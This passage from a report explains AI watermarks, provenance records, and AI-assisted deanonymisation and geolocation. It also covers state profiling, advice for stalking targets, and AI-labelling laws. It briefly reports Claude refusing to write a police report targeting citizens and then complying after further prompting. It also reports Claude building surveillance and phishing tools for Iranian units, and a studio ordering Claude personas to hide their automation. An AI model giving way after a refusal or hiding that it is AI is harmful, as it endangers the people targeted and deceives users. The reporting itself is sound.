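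*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French company Mistral on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate OpenAI allowed. The test texts differ, so the two sets of figures don't show which method is better. But the lower false-alarm rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use a hit as evidence.

Most messages that reach a target are short, and the EU code of practice that these companies signed (covered in a later section) does not require marks in outputs under 200 tokens. In principle, a detector could add up the counts from many messages by one sender. Forty messages of 25 tokens, each with 16 green, give 640 green tokens out of 1,000, and *z* rises to 8.9. This works only if the provider marks short replies and one system wrote them all. On the dating apps described earlier, two companies' models wrote the replies,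 and Anthropic had not yet started watermarking Claude's text when it counted the personas there in April 2026.

### SynthID in images and sound

A picture gives a detector far more data than a text message does, since even a profile photo 500 pixels square has 750,000 colour values, while a text message has a few dozen words. SynthID for images uses neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One makes changes to pixels across the whole picture that are too small for the eye to notice, and another learns to recognise those changes, even after someone has altered the picture in common ways. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). At that time, only selected testers could use the detector.

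The watermark covers the whole picture, so part of the picture can still carry it. Light edits, moderate cropping and screenshots often leave enough of it to detect, but heavy cropping, compression or added noise may not. If only part of a picture or video was altered with AI, Google's detector can highlight the parts that carry the watermark. For a target whose face was pasted into another scene, this may be more useful than a verdict on the whole file.

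An audio watermark is an inaudible signal in the recording. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has added the SynthID watermark to speech from ChatGPT and from its paid interface for developers. OpenAI's checker works best on clips of 10 to 60 seconds, and many voicemails are shorter than 10 seconds.

### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. The group had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. Users see these records as Content Credentials. Camera makers and news organisations use them too, so a record does not by itself mean AI was involved.

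The record, called a *manifest*, is stored inside the file with the picture or sound. It consists mainly of *assertions*, statements such as which program created the file, when, whether that program was an AI generator, and which earlier files went into it. One assertion holds a *hash*, a short code computed from the file's content. Changing even one pixel changes the code, so a check will show if someone has moved the manifest to a different file.

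A *claim* in the manifest lists the assertions, and the maker of the software or camera signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't be used to make new signatures. An organisation that vouches for the signer's identity issues a certificate stating whose key it is.

To check a suspicious file, a program verifies the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted certificates, and recomputes the hash to see whether it matches the recorded one. If someone has edited the picture since it was signed without adding a new record, the hashes differ and the check fails. If the manifest is missing, the program cannot run these checks.

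In a sample result from OpenAI's developer documentation, a successful check finds a "trusted" record that gives the issuer as OpenAI, the model as gpt-image, and the time as 18:34:12 on 27 July 2026. The SynthID check in the same sample finds nothing. Since a check can find one mark and not the other, a target should look for both. The record doesn't name the user, but the exact time and model name should help OpenAI search its logs if the police ask. This makes the record the most informative mark that a target is likely to find.

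A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the statements about a file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the picture shows what the sender claims. A scammer who steals a surgeon's holiday photo may send it with a valid record from the surgeon's camera. An AI company's signature also doesn't prove that AI created the picture. According to Anthropic's *Check if content is made with Claude*, the credential shows that Claude was involved in producing the file, but not whether Claude created the content. If someone asks Claude to convert an ordinary photo to another format, the result can carry Claude's credential.

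### One image on its way to a target

Suppose a scammer asks ChatGPT for a portrait of an army surgeon who doesn't exist. The downloaded file contains a provenance record signed by OpenAI and a SynthID watermark.

He sends the portrait through a messaging app, and the provenance record is lost. Many apps shrink pictures and save them again to reduce data use, which discards the attached data. Social networks often discard it too, partly to protect their users, since it can include where someone took the photo. The watermark is likely to survive because it is in the pixels, though each round of compression makes it harder to detect.

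When the target takes a screenshot, her phone creates a new file with no link to OpenAI's record. The watermark may still be readable. If she crops the screenshot to the face and forwards it to her daughter, the watermark may be too weak for a checker to find.

| Stage | Provenance record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The swindler downloads the portrait | Present and valid | Present |
| A messaging app shrinks it and saves it again | Usually lost | Likely to survive |
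| The target takes a screenshot | Lost | May survive |
| Someone crops and compresses the screenshot | Lost | May be undetectable |
| Someone passes on the original file unchanged | Present and valid | Present |

Targets should test the earliest copy available. Saving the picture from the chat is better than taking a screenshot, and a target who sends it to the police should attach it as a file. If the scammer also emailed the picture, that copy may still hold the provenance record.

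OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) argues for using both marks because the record holds more information and the watermark lasts longer. Some systems also use a watermark, or a fingerprint computed from the picture, to look up a stored copy of the lost record. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig's *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) mentions Adobe as a company that works with fingerprints. This helps a target only if the generator's maker stored the record and the checking tool searches for it.

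The swindler in this example left the marks in place. People who want to remove them often can, and others choose a generator that adds none. The marks therefore work against wrongdoers who are careless or don't know about them. There may be many such people, but the marks are weakest against organised groups.

### Live calls and open-weight models

A live phone call has no provenance record, because these records attach to files. The speech itself could carry a watermark, but the target would need a recording to test for it, and recording a call without the other person's consent is unlawful in some places. The phone network also compresses the speech. OpenAI says its checker may miss a watermark if the clip is short or the sound has changed significantly, and an ordinary scam call may well involve both.

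Voicemails and voice messages are easier to check because the target has a recording. But a check can find a mark only if the swindler used a company that marks its audio and a public tool can read that mark. ElevenLabs, whose service cloned the voices in two of the listening experiments described earlier, was not among the companies Google listed when it opened its detector to the public in October 2026. The detector may therefore find no mark in many of the cloned voices a target might hear, so calling the relative back remains the better test.

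Someone who runs an open-weight model also controls the software around it, so they can leave out any watermark that the software adds. SynthID-Text, textGrain and the green-list scheme all act when the software chooses the next token, and are not part of the model's weights, the numbers that people download. The same goes for a mark that a separate program adds to a picture after the model has made it.

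Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which make open image models, build invisible watermarks into some of them, using a public software library that contains both the marker and the detector. Meta has worked with researchers on marks that the model adds as it generates the picture, which would be harder to leave out. For now, a picture from an open-weight model may still carry no mark.

### Who marks content and who can check it

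The largest providers mark much more of their output than they did a year ago. The table shows the marking practices, as of early December 2026, of the three whose marks a target is most likely to be able to use.

| Provider | Marks in text | Marks in files | Who can check text | Who can check files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in Gemini, since 2024 | SynthID in images, video and audio | The public detector does not take text | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
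| OpenAI | textGrain in ChatGPT, in the EU only; optional for developers worldwide | Provenance record and SynthID in images, SynthID in audio, provenance record in PDFs | Approved research institutions | Anyone |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | Provenance record, on supported file types | Approved organisations, including police, media and EU civil society groups | Anyone |

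Kohli (2026) announced Google's public SynthID Detector on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. It checks photos, videos and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Before that, a target had to know which company to suspect, because Gemini could read only Google's marks and OpenAI's checker could read only OpenAI's. Google told Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, that people cannot use the detector without an account from one of the big companies.

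OpenAI's own checker covers less, but a hit means that the mark came from OpenAI, so the target knows where to send a report. It accepts images, audio files and PDFs. Companies can also build the check into their own services. OpenAI reserves higher limits for projects in the public interest, such as newsrooms and fact-checkers, and excludes commercial fraud prevention, so a dating app testing every new profile picture would have to stay within the ordinary limits.

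Targets of sexual or humiliating fakes have reason to ask what happens to a file they upload. Anthropic's file checker runs in the browser, and the file never leaves the user's device, but the checker reads only provenance records, not watermarks. OpenAI says it uses uploaded files only for the check and does not store them unless the law requires it. A target who can't bear to upload a picture can first try a program that reads provenance records on her own computer.

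Anyone can check a picture, but most people have no way to test writing for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because it could miss marks or raise false alarms. That worry is reasonable, since teachers or employers might treat a positive result as proof of cheating. Companies such as Pangram sell text detectors to the public, but these don't have the providers' keys and judge only the style.

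A target with a long series of letters therefore has to go through someone else. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, law enforcement, fact-checkers, independent researchers and, in the EU, civil society groups among those who can apply for access. A victim-support charity or a detective could in principle have the letters tested. OpenAI currently considers applications only from research, academic and similar institutions, so a police force would have to ask the company for records instead.

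Coverage also depends on when the content was made. OpenAI started attaching provenance records to images in 2024 and added SynthID watermarks in May 2026. Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026 and has since extended it to 19 models, though on six of the older ones the mark is unreliable when a developer changes certain settings. A fraud that began last winter may have used one of these companies' products before it started marking its output.

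Outside these companies, coverage is patchy. The best count comes from an audit of 50 widely used AI image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues published in 2025. Only 19 (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking, meaning marks that software can find. Only four (8%) had adequate visible labels for *deepfakes*, realistic fakes of existing people, places or events. The researchers also published their detection tool so that others could repeat the audit.

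The audit took place before the EU's marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, so it measured a baseline, not breaches of the law. Around 190 organisations have signed the EU code since, so the share has probably risen. The audit counted generators, not pictures, and did not measure which generators swindlers prefer. The researchers give two reasons why the share might stay low. Providers want to offer customers pictures without any sign of AI, and many products combine one company's model with another company's app, which makes it less clear who should add the mark.

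Platforms decide how much of a mark remains by the time a target sees the picture. They could read a provenance record on upload and show a label to everyone who views the picture, even if they strip the data afterwards. Meta says it adds visible and invisible marks to its own AI images and uses C2PA labels, but at the time of the audit it had not shared the detector for its invisible mark. OpenAI has had its products certified as conforming to the C2PA standard so that platforms can recognise and pass on its records. To find out whether a particular messaging app does this, a target has to test it with a picture of her own.

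### What a mark, or no mark, tells a target

The odds calculation from the previous section applies here too. When a detector flags a 200-token passage for OpenAI's text watermark, the odds that the passage is marked are multiplied by 80, the 80% detection rate divided by the 1% false-alarm rate. Even odds become 80 to 1. If only one passage in 100 is marked, the odds become 80 to 99, so the flagged passage is still slightly more likely to be unmarked. At Mistral's false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detection rate of 93% gives a multiplier of 930, which raises the chance that the flagged passage is marked to 90% in the one-in-100 case.

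A watermark detected in a picture or a long text is strong evidence of AI involvement. Simons writes that a SynthID mark in a picture "almost guarantees" it. A valid provenance record is even stronger evidence, because a false one would require someone to steal or misuse a signing key.

A missing mark is very weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Take the audit's 38% as a rough guess at the share of AI pictures that carry a mark, and suppose that four in five marks survive until the picture reaches the target. A checker would then find a mark in about 30% of AI pictures and none in the other 70%. It would also find none in practically all genuine pictures. Finding no mark therefore multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by about 0.7 (70% divided by about 100%), which lowers an even chance to 41%. If the sender deliberately chose a generator that doesn't add marks, finding none doesn't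 change the odds at all. A scammer who points out that a picture has no watermark hasn't shown that it is genuine either.

A detected watermark shows only that an AI system processed the content. Claude's translations carry its watermark because Claude chooses every word, so a marked love letter may come from a sincere person who writes poor English. If Claude only corrects a letter's spelling, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A mark on a picture may mean that AI drew the whole face or that it only brightened the background. For a target deciding whether to send money, checking for a watermark doesn't replace checking who the sender is.

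A target can damage her own evidence by editing it with an AI tool. If she asks ChatGPT to sharpen a dark photo of a smashed door, the new file may carry OpenAI's marks, and the man she accuses can cite a genuine test result when he claims she faked it. She should keep the original untouched, do any enlarging or brightening on a copy with ordinary software, and give the police both.

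## Signs that someone is using AI to find or profile you

When someone uses AI to find or profile a target, the answers go to the user, so the target has no voicemail, picture or long letter that she could test, even imperfectly. A former partner may want to know where she took a photo, or which anonymous forum account is hers. A security service may want a file on everyone who posted about a protest. The AI can work from what the target and others have published, without contacting her or touching her devices.

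Each step may also look harmless to anyone who examines it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra et al., 2026) calls a privacy harm *compositional* when every step is lawful on its own, the harm depends on all the steps, and together they carry information out of the setting where a person shared it, with real consequences for that person. In the paper's example, someone confides in a friend, who mentions it at dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. Likewise, a platform that watches for break-ins would find nothing wrong with a stranger reading public posts.

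### What AI can infer from public material

Writing style and subject matter can be enough to identify an author. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the author of a single text with no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples. One test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference, whose authorship had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent comments on Reddit, a discussion site, and for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Other posts under a username may reveal the person's real name.

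The models rely on what they learned about a writer in training, so people who publish little are much harder to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. The searcher can also tell which answers to trust, because Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. Deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models, and having AI rewrite a text only partly hid its author.

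AI agents, which carry out searches and other steps on their own, can identify the person behind an anonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had the agent search the web for each person. It identified 226 (67%) at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile. These users had not tried to hide, and the researchers consider them much easier to identify than most pseudonymous people. The agent also named the wrong person 25 times, and a mistake like that could lead a stalker to someone else's home.

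The searcher may not need to ask for a name. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which AI agents sometimes linked anonymised records to real people without being asked. The logs of such a conversation could therefore contain a target's identity but no instruction to identify her.

A stalker who knows your name can have an AI agent compile other information about you. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 consenting researchers, starting from each person's name and employer. The best version of the agent found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. Human experts found about 15, all correct, in 18 minutes. Academics have unusually full public records, so the agent would find less about most people.

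Photos reveal locations less reliably, but often enough to matter. *Where or Who* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 4,536 pictures from Flickr. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24% of them within a kilometre of the right spot, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17%. A specialised tool that compares each picture with a large collection of located ones placed 25%, but only 12% after the researchers removed other pictures by the same photographers from that collection. A target's older pictures can thus help someone locate a new one, if the older ones' locations are public.

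*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used photos closer to those that would interest a stalker. The 500 photos, taken in California, included staged selfies and pictures of private homes. GPT-5's first guess fell within about 560 metres for 17% of them, compared with 6% for members of the public. Blurring the obvious clues gave limited protection because the models could use others. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 models were 61% accurate on pictures like those on social media, but poor on generic street scenes.

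### Profiling by states

States use AI on the same public material, and some add data that only a government can get. Anthropic banned 16 accounts used by two linked units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build a new interface for Arman, a shared case-management system in which each person's file held a national ID, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and an "action" tab. The unit also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The account holders could not have detected the analysis, because X does not tell users who has read their public posts.

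The second unit, based in Qom, used Claude to build tools, some of which could have left traces. One was a phishing page for national IDs, and anyone who visited it might still have its address in their browser history. Another reported Telegram accounts in bulk, so its victims might have noticed a suspension. A third was a Firefox add-on that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested identities from social networks. A target could have found it in her list of add-ons only if it ran in her own browser, but Anthropic describes a unit member using it to harvest identities in bulk, so it may have run only on the unit's computers.

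Lakana 360, the platform for Mali's intelligence service, collects call records, text messages and voice traffic from the mobile networks, so scanning a subscriber's phone would not detect it. Changing numbers gives less protection because the platform can recognise a voice across SIM cards. It also flags people who use encryption or a VPN, a service that hides which sites someone visits. The consultant who built the platform removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers, so a dossier can be written without creating a warrant record that a lawyer might later find.

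For people profiled by a state, the first sign may well be action that officials take against them. In a Chinese case that Anthropic describes, Claude refused a request to write a police report but complied after further prompting. The report named ten private citizens for measures that included coercive summonses and close monitoring of their movements. Someone who received such a summons could not tell from it that AI had helped to choose them.

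### Signs a target can look for

Individual stalkers seldom have access to a phone network. Some combine online searches with physical tracking or access to the target's accounts, which can leave signs.

| Sign | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An alert about an unknown tracker | Someone else's Bluetooth tag is moving with the target | Trackers with their own mobile connection, and location sharing through an account |
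| A stalkerware scan | A known spying app is on the phone | New or disguised apps, and access to online backups with a stolen password |
| Account login records | Which devices are signed in, and roughly where and when | Someone using a device that is already signed in, and anyone who reads only public posts |
| A fake profile of the target | Someone is using her name or pictures | Who runs it, and copies on services she does not use |
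| A stranger who knows too much | Information about her has reached that person | How it got there |

None of these signs shows whether AI was involved. iPhones and Android phones warn their owners when an unknown tracking tag, such as an Apple AirTag, travels with them for some time. The alert may come hours after someone planted the tag, and it may have an innocent cause, such as keys borrowed from a relative. The tag's serial number can help the police find the account linked to the tag.

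*Stalkerware* is spying software that someone installs on another person's phone, usually after a few minutes with the device. A scan for stalkerware looks mainly for known apps, so a clean result does not rule out spying. It also cannot detect whether a former partner still knows the password to the target's online account.

Login records can reveal that someone has access to an account even when there is no spying app on the phone. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage connected victims' WhatsApp accounts to devices it controlled, and suppressed read receipts so that victims would not notice it copying their conversations. WhatsApp lists linked devices in its settings, so an unfamiliar device there might have revealed the access.

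A stranger who knows too much is the sign most closely connected with AI searching. The target can ask where the stranger could have found each piece of information. If he quotes a message she sent only to her sister, he has probably got into an account or device, or her sister has told someone. If he knows which gym she uses and she has posted pictures taken there, he could have identified it from the pictures, with or without AI. Odd mistakes are a weaker clue. Chen and colleagues' agent got about seven facts wrong per person, so a stranger who thinks she has a degree that belongs to someone with the same name may have read a compiled profile, but commercial people-search sites make similar mistakes.

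A target with her own website can also check its records for visits by AI programs. Some AI companies' programs identify themselves when they fetch a page for a user, so the visit may appear there. The records do not show who the user was, and such visits are usually innocent. *Who Owns This Agent (2026)* proposes tracing an agent's owner by having an authority plant a marker at a point where the agent interacts with the outside world. This would not work if the agent only read old posts on sites without a marker.

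### One case that chat records revealed

A stalker's AI chat records can reveal activity that the target could not see. Police may find these records on a seized phone or get them from the AI company, and the conversations have no special protection in court, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

In a Florida case, OpenAI itself reported the user. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's coverage, reports that a 21-year-old woman ended a six-month relationship with Darren Zhou, a financial analyst, in March 2026. She did so by phone because she feared his reaction. He kept contacting her from app-generated phone numbers. He also told ChatGPT about her interests and the places she often went, and later about plans to rape and kill her. According to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026),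 which draws on the Palm Beach Post, he told ChatGPT that she did not yet know of the threats.

She could see the harassment and saved many screenshots of it, but she had no way to see the plan. OpenAI reported the conversations to the FBI, which passed two months of records to the county sheriff's office in May. Officers checked that she was safe, and detectives compared the records with her screenshots before arresting Zhou on 29 May. He pleaded guilty in August, as Colton (2026) reported in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, and received eight years' probation under a deal that spared him prison.

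The police file contained Zhou's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so it did not show what the AI had contributed. Neither account suggests that ChatGPT found her for him, since he already knew where she went. IT之家 notes that OpenAI still rarely reports users to the police on its own initiative, so a target cannot count on it to do so.

### Keeping a record without alerting the stalker

Victim-support bodies advise targets to record the whole pattern, since a single incident may look trivial. Safety Net, a project of the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, recommends a log with the date, time and place of each incident, any witnesses, any technology they suspect was used, and the name of any officer they told. Targets should also quickly take screenshots of anything the sender could delete, showing the sender's number or address and the date. If they suspect that someone has searched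 for them online, they can also note what the person knew and where else that information existed.

The Stalking Prevention, Awareness, and Resource Center, a US organisation, publishes a form for such a log. It warns that the stalker may eventually see the log, because it could become evidence, so the target should leave out anything she does not want him to know, such as a new address. If he may have access to her phone or accounts, she should keep the log elsewhere and look for help on a device he has never handled, such as a friend's.

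A stalker may notice when a tracker stops moving, a spying app stops sending data or a password no longer works, and some stalkers become more dangerous when they lose access. Removing the tracker or app can also destroy evidence. Safety Net therefore advises targets to plan with a victim advocate first. But leaving a tracker in place lets the stalker keep following the target, so the right choice depends on how dangerous the stalker is and how soon the police can act. A target in immediate danger should get to a safe place and call the emergency number rather than stop to collect evidence.

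Chatbots are a poor substitute for an advocate. Prakash and colleagues (2026) had experts review answers from four models, two of them built for people facing violence from a partner, in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) reports that the experts rated most of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and that 60% lacked critical safety warnings. It also cites a review in which 16 of 36 chatbots built to address domestic violence had no privacy policy. Even a chatbot that gives good advice may keep the conversation on the phone, where a stalker who knows the passcode can read it.

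## Laws that require AI content and AI callers to be labelled

Chatbots, cloned voices and fake videos can deceive people only once they reach them, and several governments now require companies or users to disclose at that point that AI is involved. Such disclosure can't alert a target whom a stalker profiles without contact.

The duty to label can fall on the AI provider, which can build marks and notices into its system; the platform, which can keep the marks and show them to viewers; and the user, who can label what they publish. A *label* is something a person can see or hear, such as the words "AI generated". Machine-readable marks, such as watermarks, help only a target who thinks to check for them.

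### The European Union's four duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four disclosure duties, all of which now apply. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the "digital omnibus", postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 but changed only one of the Article 50 dates. According to the amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers with systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

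| Duty | Who must act | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | AI provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-made text, images, sound and video | AI provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Professional user | 2 August 2026 |
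| Label deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that no editor has reviewed | Professional user | 2 August 2026 |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. Anyone affected can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, so a target who finds an old one online may have no grounds for a complaint under Article 50.

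The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. An AI system should say at the start of a phone call that it is AI, and a tone alone is not enough. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does calling the system an "assistant". Providers must also design their systems to disclose that they are AI when someone asks or seems to be mistaken about it. Companion chatbots will probably need to repeat the notice, because users may become attached to them. The dating-app studio's order to Claude never to disclose the automation contradicts these rules.

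AI agents, which can write emails or make bookings for someone, should also disclose whom they act for. A target who receives unwanted messages from an agent may need to know this more than they need to know that AI wrote the messages.

Police may use an undercover chatbot without disclosing it if the law authorises them to. But an AI hotline or chatbot through which the public reports crimes must identify itself as AI, so a fraud victim should know whether a person is taking her report. The first duty does not cover systems that collect data without conversing with anyone, so it leaves out most profiling. The next section covers the rules on automated decisions.

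### What the code of practice adds

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatories promise to put two kinds of mark in pictures, sound and video, to offer a free checker, and to make their checkers work together by 2 February 2027.

The checker must also let people download a digitally signed result, with a timestamp and a hash of the file. A target can give the police both the result and the file, and an officer can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the one the target tested.

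The result won't name the person who made the fake. Under the code, companies can choose whether to log their output, and logging creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts. The Commission also thinks providers should not process information about creators in order to mark their content, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). The company that a mark identifies may therefore no longer have the logs.

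By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning company, is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 50, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

### Private users and sexual fakes

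The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. The European Commission's example is an individual who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A man who posts a fake video of his former partner out of spite therefore probably has no duty under the Act to label it. Someone who regularly earns money from fakes counts as a professional, so the Act requires a romance scammer to label his deepfakes.

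heise online's *AI Transparency* reported that a draft of the guidelines would have required labels on privately made content that could influence political opinion once it reached social platforms. The final list of exempt uses has no such limit. Even the draft would have done little for a stalking victim, whose case is seldom political.

Labels would do little for a person depicted in a sexual fake, since the picture humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake. The EU has gone further than labelling for these fakes. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and general ones that foreseeably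 and repeatably produce such images because the provider has no adequate safeguards (European Union, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The regulation leaves criminal law in place, which prosecutors will probably need against someone who makes such an image at home, since the Act's exemption for private use seems to apply to this ban too.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It requires providers to put hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, to offer users a visible label, and to run a free public checker. It does not cover text, so it does not apply to love letters written by a chatbot. State and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $150,000. Targets cannot sue under the Act (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

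Originally, only providers with more than a million monthly users had to comply. A later law, SB 1000, removed that threshold with immediate effect on 30 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). SB 1000 also rewrote the provisions on checkers and provenance data, so companies have to read it together with the duties below, which come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025).

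From January 2027, the 2025 bill requires social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard and show users what it reveals. They must not knowingly strip this data out, so fewer provenance records would be lost when someone uploads a file. The data they show must not be traceable to a particular user. These duties do not apply to phone companies or internet access providers.

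From the same date, websites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required marks. From 2028, new cameras and phones must be able to put a provenance record in the photos and recordings they capture. That would help targets show that their own photos are genuine.

### China, India and South Korea

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI providers to add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata that give the provider's name or code and a content number. People who post AI-made content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers when a file is AI-made. If the hidden label is missing but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-made. If there is no hidden label or declaration but the platform finds traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected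 AI.

A provider in China can supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it, but must first explain the user's duty to label the content and then keep the related logs for at least six months. Of the rules compared here, this one does the most to preserve evidence about the user. It also gives the state a record of people who had innocent reasons for wanting an unlabelled file.

Under rules India changed in February 2026, online services that let people make synthetic images, audio or video must label them and, where technically feasible, embed lasting data about their origin. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic posts. A network that fails to do so can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

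South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer generative AI to notify their customers and to label the output, with a clearer notice for deepfakes. People who only use such a service have no duty under the act. The maximum fine for failing to notify is 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year.

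### AI voices on US phone calls

The United States regulates AI phone calls mainly through consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers using such voices must identify who is responsible for the call, but the ruling does not require them to disclose that the voice is AI. The FCC proposed such a requirement later that year.

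Someone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. This is a stronger right than California or the EU's Article 50 gives a target, but the target must first find the caller and then show that the voice was artificial, which listeners and software often cannot determine. Courts may also disagree with the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow it. It is unclear whether the law covers a live scammer who uses voice-changing software.

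| Place | AI provider | Platform or carrier | User | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Marks output, discloses chatbots | Encouraged to keep marks | Labels deepfakes, if professional | August 2026, older systems' marks December 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California | Marks images, video and audio | Shows and keeps provenance data from 2027 | No general duty | August 2026, widened in September | $5,000 per violation per day |
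| China | Adds visible and hidden labels | Checks uploads and labels them | Declares AI content | September 2025 | Set by other laws |
| India | Labels and marks output | Asks users, checks and labels | Declares AI content on large networks | February 2026 | Loss of immunity for users' posts |
| South Korea | Notifies customers, labels output | No separate duty | None for private users | January 2026 | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
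| US phone calls | No duty | Must authenticate caller ID | Needs prior consent | AI voices since February 2024 | $500 to $1,500 per call, plus FCC fines |

### Wrongdoers will not label their fakes

Fraudsters who lie about their identity are unlikely to disclose that they use AI. Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. The law apparently did not deter the dating-app studio that used Claude personas to sell coins to Americans. Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that a new state law will require large businesses to disclose AI chatbots from 2027, but such businesses are not the ones running romance frauds.

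The duties these laws place on providers and platforms can protect targets even when the wrongdoer is dishonest, as long as he uses a mainstream product and does not tamper with the result. OpenAI marks a scammer's fake portrait whether or not he wants it to, and a platform that reads the mark can warn the target before she replies. The EU does not require a stalker who uses AI privately to label what he makes, but the provider must still mark it.

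Labelling fails when the wrongdoer is also the provider. In EU law, a company that offers an AI application under its own name is the provider of that application, even if it runs on another company's model. If the studio had offered its apps in the EU after August, the studio itself would have had the duty to disclose the bots. Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models that others build on, and the Commission only encourages their makers to add marks. Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text anyway, but most chat messages are too short for the watermark to help.

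Having a person relay the messages can also remove the duty to disclose AI use in a conversation. The European Commission exempts AI-written replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main partner in the conversation. It also warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the rule. The studio's gig workers, who tapped one of three suggested replies, would have been a borderline case. A scam-centre worker who reads a chatbot's draft and pastes it into a chat is probably exempt.

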